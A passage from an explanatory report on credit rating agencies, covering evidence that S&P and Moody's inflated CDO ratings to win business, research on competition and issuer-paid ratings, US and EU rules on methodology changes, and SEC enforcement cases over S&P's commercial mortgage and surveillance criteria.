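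The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. For the bottom fifth, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model, but S&P gave 69.4%. The top fifth had about 85% AAA and almost no adjustment. As a result, CDOs with very different collateral ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

The adjustments were not explained by things that a good analyst may know but a model leaves out, such as the skill of a CDO's manager or the terms of its insurance, or by the other protections that Griffin and Tang tested. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later, when useful judgement should have led to fewer. Griffin and Tang (2012) kept both findings in the published version.

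S&P's main model covered only defaults in the pool. S&P also analysed the timing of each deal's cash flows, and some of the 12.1 points may reflect that analysis. This probably does not justify the adjustments, however, because the deals that benefited from them did worse.

Griffin and Tang also found that S&P had not been applying its own default standard. Of the AAA CDOs that closed between January 1997 and March 2007, only 1.4% met the default probability that S&P reported for AAA, and most met only the AA standard. New deals began to comply around 1 April 2007, but S&P kept using the looser standard in its follow-up reports on older deals. The looser standard on its own was worth only about 2.7% of a deal. Griffin and Tang estimate that if S&P had followed both its model and its default standard, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB, eight notches lower.

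This evidence shows that S&P was more lenient than its own model and standards, but not why. The analysts might have been too optimistic, for example. Testing for commercial pressure requires comparing deals where the pressure was stronger with deals where it was weaker.

### Adjusting to match a competitor

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found a way to measure that pressure. S&P and Moody's had each chosen their assumptions before seeing any particular deal, so S&P happened to be stricter on some deals and Moody's on others. For 716 CDOs rated by both, the researchers obtained the inputs each agency had used and estimated how much of each CDO the agency's model would allow to be rated AAA.

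The agencies' default probabilities for the same pool differed by 30% on average, and their assumptions about how closely defaults were correlated differed by 57%. Yet they almost always gave the same rating. In a wider sample of 2,790 CDOs, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by value.

Adjustments closed much of the gap between the two agencies' models. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more AAA than S&P's, S&P gave about 7 points more than its own model allowed. When S&P's model was more lenient by the same amount, Moody's exceeded its own by about 3.5 points. At both agencies, larger adjustments predicted more downgrades. When S&P had originally considered a deal's collateral riskier than Moody's had, it also later downgraded the deal by more. So the analysts' original doubts were reasonable, and S&P acted on them once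 the fees were no longer at stake.

S&P's adjustments followed Moody's model to some extent even when S&P's own model was more lenient, which fits catering less well because S&P had no need to match anyone. Griffin and colleagues suggest that this happened because banks usually sized AAA tranches to fit Moody's model. If Moody's model allowed 80% AAA and S&P's allowed 85%, a bank's decision to issue 80% would appear in the data as a negative adjustment of 5 points by S&P, even though nobody there had adjusted anything.

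Positive adjustments are different, because S&P had to agree to a tranche larger than its model allowed. Catering seems to explain most of the adjustments better than shopping does. Shopping could have produced them if S&P agreed only when its analysts honestly saw something good that the model had missed, and banks took the other deals elsewhere. The results would still have been disappointing, because the deals S&P agreed to rate would tend to be those its analysts had overestimated. But many deals would then have been rated by only one of the two agencies, whereas about 85% of the AAA money rated by either agency was rated by both.

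The later performance of the deals also counts against pure shopping. The odds of an event of default, meaning a breach of the conditions in a CDO's prospectus, were only about a third as high for deals rated AAA by one of the two agencies as for deals rated AAA by both. If both agencies had stuck to their standards, the deals with two AAA ratings should have been safer. This comparison is less convincing than the adjustments, because only 11% of the deals had a single rating and they may have been unusual in other ways. Benmelech and Dlugosz had earlier found that securities with one rating did worse, which supports shopping, but they studied the assets inside CDOs, and their data ended in January 2008, before most of the downgrades.

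### Fitch's growth and the corporate bond market

If competition for fees lowers standards, ratings should get worse when a new competitor arrives. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this with corporate bonds. Fitch grew through mergers and acquisitions, and its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than others, so they could compare how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in each, using data from 1995 to 2006.

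They found that ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points was associated with a rise equivalent to one firm in five moving up a notch. When they followed the same firms over time and controlled for their finances, the effect fell to one firm in nine and was only marginally significant. The effect was larger for firms with a lot of debt, which care more about their ratings.

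Ratings also became less informative. In one version of the test, firms with speculative-grade ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Bond yields also followed ratings less closely.

Ratings shopping is unlikely to explain this, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think the cause was reputation, since an agency with less future profit to protect has less reason to be careful.

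However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for industry effects that researchers cannot observe. For example, an industry might become safer in a way that doesn't show up in company accounts, and attract Fitch at the same time. Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this problem by allowing for fixed differences between industries and by predicting Fitch's later share from its share in 1995, before most of its growth. The two teams therefore disagree about which controls are adequate. The null result on the level of ratings makes the finding that competition inflated ratings much less secure, but it does not by itself explain why ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

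Studies of other markets have not settled the matter:

- For government debt, Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a different rival, DBRS, did.
- In Japan, S&P's ratings rose after a local agency gained NRSRO status, according to a summary by HKUST (2023), a Hong Kong university.
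- For insurance companies, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that had had only one agency.

Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, their result provides little evidence about mortgage securities and CDOs. As they point out, Fitch already had a substantial share of those markets early on, so there was no comparable arrival to study.

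### Other reasons the ratings failed

Even honest agencies could have got many of these ratings wrong, because there was little data on the new kinds of mortgage. Raiter says, however, that S&P did not use all the data it had. Investors also seem to have been badly wrong. Griffin and Tang cite an estimate that between 2003 and 2005 the market priced an index of corporate debt as though losses of 35% would occur only once every 763 years.

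The assets inside CDOs were also worse than their ratings suggested. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) examined the assets underlying 528 CDOs. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary, it found that the mortgage securities that went into CDOs did worse than other mortgage securities. An agency that treated all BBB mortgage bonds as equally risky would have underestimated the losses even if it had no wish to please a bank.

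Both agencies may also have made the same modelling mistakes. Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed that CDO values depended on inputs the agencies could not know precisely, including how likely the assets were to default together. S&P's and Moody's correlation assumptions differed too much for the agencies to have simply copied each other, but both could still have been too low. Griffin and Tang estimated that if S&P had followed its model and standards exactly, the average rating would have been BBB, which is still investment grade. Since so many securities built on subprime loans later fell to junk, the models were probably much too optimistic even before anyone adjusted the results.

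Understaffing is harder to separate from conflicts of interest. Moody's annual revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, so it could afford more analysts, and S&P could afford its new mortgage model. Not spending the money was a decision about profit, but an agency paid by investors could make the same decision. Underinvestment is evidence against the issuer-pays model only if managers expected better research to drive away customers.

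Investors also wanted AAA ratings, partly because of the capital rules tied to them, and those who mainly needed the rating itself had little reason to complain if it was too generous. Opp, Opp and Harris modelled how such rules can encourage agencies to inflate ratings. Stanton and Wallace found that credit enhancement on securities backed by commercial mortgages fell in the years up to 2007, which they interpreted as support for the model. If they are right, charging investors instead of issuers would have removed only part of the pressure to inflate ratings.

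### Where issuer-paid agencies do better

An agency that works for the issuer may also learn more about it. The issuer can show it budgets, forecasts and loan agreements under a confidentiality agreement, and the agency's analysts meet senior managers. In *Credit Rating Agencies and Accounting Fraud Detection*, Huang, Kraft and Wang tested whether this access helps agencies detect fraud by comparing S&P with Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. They studied 177 cases of accounting fraud between 1999 and 2018 at companies that both agencies rated.

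The researchers started with a statistical model that used share prices, analysts' recommendations and other signals, and classified firms correctly only 54% of the time. In a summary of the study, Huang and Wang report that adding S&P's downgrades and other negative actions increased correct classifications by 2.5% and reduced both missed frauds and false alarms. Adding Egan-Jones's increased them by about 1% but made the model miss slightly more frauds. On average, S&P's earliest negative action came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's.

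This is a real advantage for S&P, though a small one in accuracy, and it comes from a market where the conflict is weaker. S&P rates nearly all large corporate bonds regardless of payment, so a company cannot avoid a bad rating by going to a rival, as a bank could with a CDO. Griffin and colleagues cite less favourable findings on ordinary credit risk. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and less timely, and Xia found that S&P's corporate ratings improved when Egan-Jones competed with it. Egan-Jones was not competing for issuers' fees, which may be why its arrival had a better effect than the one Becker and Milbourn attribute to Fitch's.

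### Which parts of the causal claim hold up

The early steps of the argument are well supported. Banks could compare agencies and drop the stricter one, and S&P has agreed that commercial concerns influenced its work on the CDO model. It is also well established that S&P rated more of its CDOs AAA than its main model allowed, and that the deals it favoured did worse. The evidence that S&P and Moody's did this to match each other is good but less direct, because it depends on reconstructed models and on ruling out other reasons for the adjustments.

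The statistics provide much less evidence of why an agency changed a methodology or delayed a change. Griffin and his co-authors compared ratings with the agency's model and the assumptions it was using. If S&P delayed a stricter model and kept following the old one, its ratings would still match the model in use, so these studies could miss a large part of the effect of conflicts of interest. For delayed and unpublished changes, the best evidence is the agencies' own documents, which establish a commercial motive for some revisions but not all.

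It is unclear whether more competition generally makes ratings worse, because the evidence on Fitch is disputed and results elsewhere are mixed. The evidence also does not establish that the issuer-pays model caused the rating failures of 2007 and 2008. Conflicts of interest raised CDO ratings above what the agencies' own analysis justified, probably by several notches, but that analysis was also too optimistic. Many of the investors who relied on it wanted the AAA ratings as much as the issuers did.

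## What must a rating agency now do when it changes a methodology?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to write rules on how rating agencies change their methodologies. The SEC proposed them in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014. Most of the rules on methodologies took effect in June 2015, according to the SEC's adopting release, *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014). They govern how an agency makes and announces a change, but not what the new methodology contains, which US law forbids the SEC to regulate. The European Union has a similar ban, but its rules require some steps that US agencies only have to consider, such as public consultation, and set a deadline for reviewing old ratings.

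### One change under Rule 17g-8

Suppose an agency wants to raise the number of defaults it assumes in a mild downturn from 10 to 14, as in the earlier mortgage example. This would raise the credit enhancement required for a BBB rating from 5% to 7%.

The SEC's main rule on such changes is Rule 17g-8, codified as *§ 240.17g–8 Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020). Paragraph (a) lists results that a rating agency's policies must be reasonably designed to ensure. Paragraph (d) lists controls that the rating agency must "take into consideration" when it sets up its internal checks, though it may decide not to adopt them.

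Paragraph (d) covers most of what could happen before the board sees the proposal. The agency has to consider a control requiring the new default assumption to go through "an appropriate review process" and get management's approval before analysts use it. The rule gives review by people independent of those who developed the change only as an example of such a process, so an agency could adopt the control and still choose reviewers who had worked on the change.

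The agency must also consider model validation, which includes testing a new or updated model before using it and back-testing it later by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did. Public consultation is another control it must consider. If it adopts that control, it publishes the proposed move from 10 defaults to 14 before using it, makes the comments public and takes them into account. Consultation is optional, although Treasury & Risk's *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules* (2014), a news report on the rules' adoption, described policies for public input as required.

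Paragraph (d) still has some force, because an agency that rejected every control on the list would have trouble calling its internal control structure effective. The U.S. Code's *§ 78o–7*, the statute behind these rules, requires each agency to have an effective structure and its chief executive to attest to an annual report on it. But the purpose of the structure is to make staff follow the agency's own policies and methodologies, so staff who skip independent review break a policy only if the agency has one that requires it.

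Paragraph (a) first requires the board of directors, or a body that does a similar job, to approve the methodology, including its data and models. A.M. Best, a registered agency, objected that this would be too burdensome for many smaller agencies. The SEC replied that the statute already made boards responsible for overseeing the policies for determining ratings, and that a small agency could scale its procedures to its size.

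After a material change, the agency must promptly publish on its website the change, the reason for it, and the likelihood that it will alter current ratings. In the mortgage example, the agency would have to say that some BBB tranches are likely to be downgraded. Rule 17g-8 does not require the agency to say how many tranches or by how many notches, to publish results under both the old and new assumptions, or to announce the change before it takes effect.

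The agency must also disclose which version of a methodology it used for each rating, something investors could not always tell before the crisis. An investor comparing two BBB bonds, one rated in June and the other in August, could see that the first was rated under the 5% version and the second under the 7% version.

Paragraph (a) requires only that an agency have suitable policies and enforce them. An agency with good policies has not necessarily broken the rule if one change slips past them.

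### What happens to existing ratings

S&P applied its stricter July 2006 mortgage model only to new deals. Congress addressed this practice in Dodd-Frank, and Rule 17g-8 now requires agencies to apply a material change consistently to all current and future ratings "to which the changed procedures or methodologies apply".

Those last words leave a gap. Agencies often use one methodology to rate new securities and another for surveillance. If an agency changes only the first, it can argue that the change doesn't apply to old ratings. S&P might have made that argument in 2006, since its surveillance group used separate criteria. The agency would at least have to publish the change and say how likely it was to affect current ratings. Investors might then ask why its stricter view of new mortgages didn't extend to those sold a few months earlier.

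An agency that changes its surveillance methodology must apply the change to current ratings "within a reasonable period of time". Congress had told the SEC to determine a reasonable period by rule, but the SEC did not set a number of days. Its rule says that what is reasonable depends on the number of ratings, the complexity of the methodology and the type of security.

Some flexibility on timing makes sense because an agency can re-rate 50 similar bonds faster than 18,000 mortgage securities. But an agency that fears the result of a review can also cite complexity to justify taking longer.

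### Errors, and conflicts that come to light later

When an agency finds a significant error in a methodology or model that may change current ratings, it must promptly publish a notice of it. Under this rule, Moody's would have had to disclose its CPDO coding error promptly, whether or not it was ready to downgrade the notes. The rule still leaves the agency to judge whether an error is significant, though the CPDO error clearly was.

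The look-back review instead covers analysts who rate a bank's securities and then take a job at the bank. Such an analyst may have been generous in the hope of getting the job. If the analyst worked on the bank's ratings in the year before a rating action, the statute requires the agency to check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and, if appropriate, to revise it.

If the review finds that a conflict influenced a rating, Rule 17g-8 requires the agency to decide promptly whether to change it. The agency must then publish either a revised rating or an affirmation of the existing one. If it has done neither within 15 calendar days of discovering the influence, it must publicly place the rating on watch or review and explain why, so investors learn of the problem even if the agency doesn't yet know the right rating. If the agency affirms the rating, it must still describe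 the conflict, list the earlier rating actions that the conflict influenced, and explain why it is leaving the rating unchanged.

These are strong disclosures, but the statute triggers a look-back review only when a former employee moves to a company whose securities the agency rated. Most of the pressure on S&P's and Moody's criteria before 2008 came from managers who stayed at the agencies and wanted to keep their market share, so their conduct would not have triggered a review.

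### Sales staff, and the form that comes with each rating

Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5, *§ 240.17g–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a rating agency may not issue or maintain a rating if someone who helped to determine it also takes part in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales or marketing considerations. The same ban covers people who develop or approve the methodology behind the rating. When the SEC proposed this part of the rule, Courthouse News reported that the SEC had found sales employees at the three largest agencies discussing with the developers of ratings how their methods affected business.

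The ban is broad because it covers influence. A manager who set commercial goals for a new model, as the head of S&P's CDO group did, would probably put the agency in breach today, even if he never spoke to a customer. But influence is harder to prove than a job title, and the evidence in S&P's case included unusually frank emails. Under the statute, the SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for breaking the sales ban, but only if it finds that the violation affected a rating.

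Small agencies can ask for an exemption from the sales ban, because they may not have enough staff to keep sales and rating work separate. The SEC admitted that an exempted agency might find it easier to attract business with inflated ratings, and cited the CDO study by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang. It expected the agency's concern for its reputation to limit this risk somewhat.

Rule 17g-5 still allows issuers to pay for their ratings, as long as the agency discloses and manages the conflict of interest. But an agency may not rate for a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The rule is also meant to help agencies check each other's work on asset-backed securities. The bank arranging a deal must post the information it gives the agency it hired on a password-protected website, where other NRSROs can use it to produce their own ratings. *Overview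 of Rule 17g-5*, by the law firm Chapman, says that concern about ratings shopping prompted this requirement. Investors still can't use the site to find out which agencies a bank tried and then dropped, because only NRSROs have access.

Rule 17g-7 (eCFR, *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*) requires an agency to give investors a standard form whenever it issues, upgrades or downgrades a rating, and in some other cases. On the form, the agency must state the version of the methodology it used, the main assumptions, the limits of the data and who paid for the rating. For structured products, it must also give its assumptions about how likely the assets are to default together, which were among the weakest points of the old CDO models.

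The form must also name the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were wrong, and show with examples how each would affect it. For the middle tranche in the mortgage example, one would surely be the number of defaults in a mild downturn. The form could show that a rise from 10 defaults to 14 would lower the rating from BBB to BB. An investor would then know in advance how much the rating depends on a number that the agency may later revise. This requirement comes close to a small dual scoring exercise for each security, although the agency chooses the examples.

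Someone responsible for the rating must sign a statement that no other business activity influenced the rating and that it rests solely on the merits of the security. The statement covers the individual rating, not the methodology, so an analyst who faithfully applies a methodology that managers loosened to win deals could sign it in good faith.

### The European rules

Since its first version, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 on credit rating agencies* (2009) has required agencies to review old ratings after changing a methodology. Amendments in 2013 added a compulsory consultation and stricter duties on errors. The consolidated text of January 2024 contains all of these requirements.

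In the EU, the agency in the mortgage example would first publish its proposal to assume 14 defaults, with a detailed explanation of the reasons and implications, and invite comments for one month. Article 14 requires it to notify the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies, at the same time. After the month, it must tell ESMA about any changes it made because of the comments, but this duty does not give ESMA the power to approve or reject the new assumption.

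Article 8 then requires the agency to publish the final methodology, the date it will apply and the responses to the consultation. In a public consultation, investors could read complaints like the one an investment bank made privately to S&P about the agency's new CDO model. But a bank can ask the agency to keep its response confidential, and has good reason to do so when making such a complaint.

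Once the agency adopts the change, it must immediately disclose which ratings the change is likely to affect and place them under observation. It has six months to review them. If the combined effect of the changes alters a rating, the agency must re-rate the security. If this rule had applied to S&P when it changed its mortgage model in July 2006, the affected securities would have gone under observation that month and the review would have ended by January 2007, about six months before S&P's first mass warning on subprime securities. S&P could still have argued that its surveillance ratings were not based on the changed model, but the EU text gives that argument less support because it covers all ratings that "have been based on" the methodology.

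The duties on errors are also stricter. The agency must immediately notify ESMA and every affected issuer of the error, correct it and, if it affects ratings, publish it. The agency must then carry out the same six-month review as for any other change, so it has much less to gain by describing an unwelcome change as a correction.

Every one of these procedures depends on what counts as material. Rule 17g-8 uses the word without defining it. ESMA's *Article 8(5a) and Article 14(3)* (2023), an answer to a question about the regulation, gives five examples of changes that might qualify:

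- a change in the key criteria
- a change in key assumptions or variables
- a change in the weight of qualitative and quantitative factors
- a change in how the agency assesses the factors that drive a rating
- any change that directly or indirectly affects a significant number of ratings

The move from 10 defaults to 14 fits the second example. The last example depends on a change's effect rather than the kind of edit, so it could cover a change that an agency calls technical, such as a shortcut in a tranching tool.

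The EU also requires some practices that US agencies need only consider. Under the EU regulation, methodologies must be rigorous, systematic, continuous and open to validation against historical experience, including back-testing. Agencies must review them at least once a year. An annex requires a review function independent of the business lines responsible for ratings, although ESMA can exempt agencies with fewer than 50 employees. Staff who work on ratings may not negotiate fees, and their pay may not depend on the revenue the agency earns from the companies they rate.

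| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Agency must consider it | Required, with exemptions for some small agencies |
| Back-testing | Agency must consider it | Required, and ESMA checks it |
| Public consultation | Agency must consider it | Required, for one month |
| Notice to the regulator | Afterwards, if the change makes the agency's registration materially inaccurate | On publishing the proposal, and again after the consultation |
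| Existing ratings | Consistent application; a "reasonable period" for surveillance changes | Under observation at once; review within six months |
| Errors | Prompt public notice if significant and likely to matter to current ratings | Immediate notice to ESMA and issuers; correction; review within six months |
| Regulator may set the content | No | No |

From January 2028, agencies must also submit their methodologies, changes and error notices to a central European database when they publish them. This should make it easier for outsiders to see how often each agency changes its criteria.

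Both systems draw on an older code of conduct for rating agencies, which the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of securities regulators, published in 2004 and has since revised. Under the code, agencies should disclose material changes to their methodologies, if possible before the changes take effect. IOSCO cannot enforce the code, and Moody's broke a similar promise in its own code within a year.

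### Why regulators may not write the methodology

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 bars the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them. Congress kept this ban in 2010, when Dodd-Frank ordered the SEC to make rules about methodologies. The two provisions are consistent only if the SEC regulates how an agency approves, applies and discloses a methodology, and leaves the assumptions to the agency. In the mortgage example, the SEC can ask whether the board approved the move to 14 defaults, but it can't tell the agency that the right number is 16.

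The statute doesn't explain the ban, but there are good arguments for it. If the SEC chose the assumptions about defaults, investors might treat a AAA rating as a government guarantee and blame the SEC when the security failed. The statute also forbids rating agencies from implying that the US government has approved their ratings. Agencies rate government debt too, so a government with power over methodologies could use it to improve its own rating.

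S&P and Moody's usually gave CDO tranches the same rating before 2008, despite using different assumptions. This weakens another argument, that different methodologies protect the market from a shared mistake.

Article 23 of the EU regulation just as plainly prohibits ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methodologies. An agency in the EU may endorse a foreign rating for regulatory use in the EU only if the foreign country prevents its own authorities from interfering in this way. If Congress let the SEC set default assumptions, ratings made in the United States could become ineligible for endorsement.

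The line between process and substance is not always clear. ESMA must examine agencies' back-testing results and check that the agencies have a way of taking them into account. It can therefore press an agency about a model that keeps failing, but without telling it what to use instead. The SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate them with integrity, and it must consider whether the agency's ratings of those securities have been inaccurate over a sustained period. The ban is also no defence against a fraud case. Rule 17g-8 requires each rating symbol to have a clear definition and the same meaning for every type of security. Moody's practice of letting each structured finance group pick its own Aaa limit would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

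Process rules work best against secret departures from published criteria. The statute lets the SEC act when an agency issues ratings in material contravention of its own procedures, and requires SEC staff to examine every agency at least once a year, including on whether it follows those procedures. An agency can choose its own standard, but the SEC can hold it to what it publishes.

The rules do much less to stop an agency from openly adopting a bad standard. Under the present US rules, Moody's could still have loosened its Aaa limit in 2004 by getting its board's approval, publishing the new limit with its analytical argument, and saying that some tranches would qualify for a higher grade. Investors would have known about the change, which is an improvement. But they might not have objected, since many of them wanted Aaa ratings too, and bankers would have learned which agency gave Aaa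 ratings most easily.

The hardest case to regulate is an agency that fails to change its methodology, because the duties in paragraph (a) to publish and apply a change begin only when the agency makes one. An agency that holds back a stricter model, as S&P did with its CDO model for more than a year, has no change to publish. In the United States, an agency need only consider adopting periodic review and back-testing of its methodologies. The EU's annual review makes it harder to ignore an outdated model, but the agency still decides whether the evidence calls for a new one. The re-rating duty may even encourage delay, because an agency that must review thousands of old ratings every time it improves a model has a reason to improve it less often.

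## Have the rules on methodology changes worked?

The changes seem to have worked only in part. S&P now reviews old ratings after changing its criteria, which it did not do in 2006. But in 2011 it rated commercial mortgage securities by a different method from the one it had published, and the SEC later accused a smaller agency, Morningstar Credit Ratings, of something similar. Economists who compared ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act found no gain in accuracy, although their data ended three years before most of the rules on methodologies took effect.

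### How S&P loosened its commercial mortgage ratings

Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) work like the residential kind, except that the loans are on offices, shops, hotels, warehouses and blocks of flats. S&P relied heavily on the debt service coverage ratio to estimate how many borrowers would default in a downturn. This ratio is a property's yearly income after expenses divided by the year's loan payments. If it is below 1, the property doesn't earn enough to pay its mortgage.

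In June 2009 S&P published a table of assumed yearly payments for each type of building, rather than relying only on the payment in the loan contract. These payments, known as loan constants, were 8.25% of the loan for offices and shops and 10% for hotels, which was usually more than borrowers really paid. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015), which contains the charges against the manager Barbara Duka, S&P began using the higher of the published and actual constants in March 2010. In December 2010 Duka's group, which rated new CMBS, replaced the published constant with the average of the two.

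Suppose an office building has a $10 million mortgage. In S&P's imagined downturn it would earn $770,000 a year and be worth $9.5 million.

| Payment assumed | Loan constant | Yearly payment | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published constant | 8.25% | $825,000 | 0.93 |
| Average of the two | 7.25% | $725,000 | 1.06 |
| Actual loan | 6.25% | $625,000 | 1.23 |

S&P's model counted a loan as defaulting if the ratio was below 1 and the borrower owed more than the building was worth. This borrower owes more than $9.5 million, so the loan defaults under the published constant but not under the average. In a pool of 100 loans of this size on buildings of varying quality, the published constants might produce 40 defaults and the averages 29. If each default loses half the loan, the credit enhancement required for AAA falls from 20% to 14.5%, and the bank can sell $855 million of AAA securities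 from the $1 billion pool instead of $800 million.

The number of defaults is invented, but the two percentages match a July 2011 Goldman Sachs deal. S&P gave a preliminary AAA rating to securities with 14.5% credit enhancement, although its published method would have required about 20%. The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2017) puts the AAA requirement for a deal backed by Freddie Mac loans at 10% using the averages and about 15.5% using the published constants.

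S&P used the averages for eight deals in 2011. Before each sale, it gave investors a report explaining the ratings. The SEC charged that these reports contained more than 40 coverage ratios calculated with the published constants and none calculated with the averages. On at least four of the deals, the group did give the issuer the ratios calculated with the averages. Duka and her deputy added a sentence about considering both constants to the reports, and the deputy later testified that it was "written to be vague".

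S&P had internal controls that should have caught this. Its five-step process for changing criteria was designed to involve experts from outside the group that rated the deals. A separate team was reviewing the CMBS model, but Duka's group changed the model halfway through the review and the team kept checking the old version. The problem came to light when several potential investors asked why the Goldman Sachs deal had so little protection. S&P's senior managers looked into it, found the averages and withdrew the preliminary ratings on that deal and one other.

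### Was the change made to win business?

The SEC's enforcement staff said that Duka had loosened the method to attract issuers. Judge James Grimes disagreed after hearing nine days of evidence. In the SEC's *Initial Decision* (2017), he found no evidence that she had acted for a commercial purpose, or for any reason except that she believed the change was analytically justified.

The change had a respectable argument behind it. Interest rates were low in late 2010, and one of Duka's analysts testified that the published constants were making the model predict that every loan would default before it fell due. But the loans had fixed rates, so payments could not rise during the loan, and the risk was greater at the end, when the borrower might have to refinance at a higher rate. Issuers had also turned S&P down at least seven times over several months because of contract terms unrelated to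 the model. Duka's group was short of staff, and by late January 2011 Duka was considering turning deals away.

Still, "no evidence" seems too strong given the documents Grimes cites. On 13 December 2010 Duka and a colleague reported losing two deals because of S&P's criteria, and the next day they met a senior criteria officer, Francis Parisi, to discuss the constants. The analyst who had criticised the published constants also conceded that people at S&P believed lower credit enhancement would bring in business. Someone can honestly hold an analytical view that is also good for sales, and emails may then never show whether the analysis or the sales mattered more.

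Nobody took notes at Duka's meeting with Parisi. Duka said Parisi had agreed to the new method in general. Parisi said he had understood her to be asking about one deal and had approved nothing. Duka thought recording the decision was Parisi's job, but both remembered him telling her to document any change, and that instruction ultimately decided the case. Grimes found that Duka had negligently failed to make sure investors were told about the change, dismissed most of the other charges and fined her $7,500.

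A Supreme Court decision about how the SEC had appointed its judges then entitled Duka to a new hearing. She instead settled for the same $7,500, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2018) says that the change lowered credit enhancement by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points on seven of the eight deals. It makes no finding about a commercial motive.

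The case took almost four years, and only the simplest part survived. The SEC could compare two documents to prove that the published method differed from the actual one, but it could not prove to the judge why they differed.

### The "Great Depression" article

After S&P withdrew the ratings in July 2011, it lost much of its business in rating new CMBS. It tried to return to the market in 2012 with new criteria, which set a target of about 20% credit enhancement for AAA tranches in a typical deal. This time S&P published the proposal and asked for comments. It also argued in an article that commercial mortgages had lost about 20% in conditions like the Great Depression, so a AAA tranche with 20% protection could survive a similar depression.

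Parisi did the research, and the SEC (2015) describes his handwritten notes in an order separate from the Duka charges. In April 2012 some of his loss estimates were above 50%, and he wrote that he was "not sure of justification" for the 20% figure the criteria committee was considering. When he finished his independent analysis, he estimated losses of about 29.5%. At that level a $1 billion pool would support $705 million of AAA securities, compared with $800 million under the proposal.

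He then talked to the group that would be using the criteria, changed the analysis and got a result that supported 20%. The article did not adequately explain three of the choices behind this number:

- The data included mortgages made as early as 1900, many of which the Depression never touched.
- The loss figures had been discounted for the passage of time, which made them smaller and was not standard in the industry.
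- S&P left out defaulted loans that took more than three years to resolve, and these included many of the worst losses.

Parisi complained to a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch", but in a later self-evaluation he praised his part in it and wrote about balancing the best theoretical solution with the best business solution. The SEC fined him $25,000 and barred him from working for a registered rating agency, according to NYU Law's database of enforcement cases.

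S&P also misdescribed the criteria themselves. It told investors that they supported approximately 20% protection for a AAA rating on a well-diversified deal. Before adopting the criteria, S&P had tested them on a sample of deals, eight of which fitted its description of a typical deal. Those eight needed between 14.8% and 21.3% protection for a AAA rating, with an average of 18.8%. Six of them had too few loans to count as well diversified, and with more loans they would have needed even less protection.

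Public consultation is of little use if the agency can choose which of its own results to publish. S&P had consulted the public, written up its evidence and tested the effect on real deals, which is much of what reformers ask for. But it did not show investors the 29.5% estimate or an accurate account of the test, so they could not comment on either.

Baghai and Becker later studied this episode in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* (2020). They found that after S&P lost its standing in the CMBS market, its ratings became more generous than its competitors', and it won back some business. This counts against the argument that agencies need little regulation because a damaged reputation will discipline them.

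### The surveillance workaround

S&P's other failure in these years is harder to condemn. In August 2012 it published new criteria for monitoring old residential mortgage securities. These included a table of loss severities, the share of a defaulted loan that the lender never recovers. S&P assumed a severity of 40% for prime loans in pools formed before 2005. Its analysts thought this was too high for 15-year loans whose borrowers had already repaid much of the debt, because a lender who seized the house would probably recover most of the rest.

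S&P usually assumed a loss of 20% on each defaulted loan in these pools, instead of 40%. If a tenth of the loans default, this lowers the expected loss from 4% of the pool to 2%. The SEC (2015) found that S&P had used lower loss severities in this way for about 150 deals between October 2012 and January 2014, and that only three of its press releases on the resulting rating decisions properly explained the departure.

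The analysts relied on a paragraph in the criteria that allowed extra analysis in limited circumstances, which S&P expected to arise in fewer than 10% of cases. The 150 deals were about 3% of the 5,000 under review, well under that figure. But senior criteria staff told the analysts that the paragraph was for unusual deals and that they could not apply it systematically to a whole class. The analysts carried on, and in July 2013 they asked a criteria committee to amend the table and told it that they were already using the lower numbers. The committee asked for more research and did not make them stop.

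The analysts finally stopped in January 2014, and reviews of many of these securities then fell behind schedule pending a decision. In August, S&P's highest criteria board concluded that the lower severities had been right in the vast majority of cases. S&P published an explanation the next month.

S&P's staff broke the firm's procedures to use what was probably a better number. S&P took more than a year to approve a change to its criteria that nearly everyone inside the firm agreed was a correction, but under another policy it gave the same analysts six months to review about 60,000 ratings. Approval rules work badly without a quick way to make uncontroversial changes, because people with deadlines can easily get round a slow process. These circumstances don't excuse the missing disclosures, which would have taken a paragraph in each press release.

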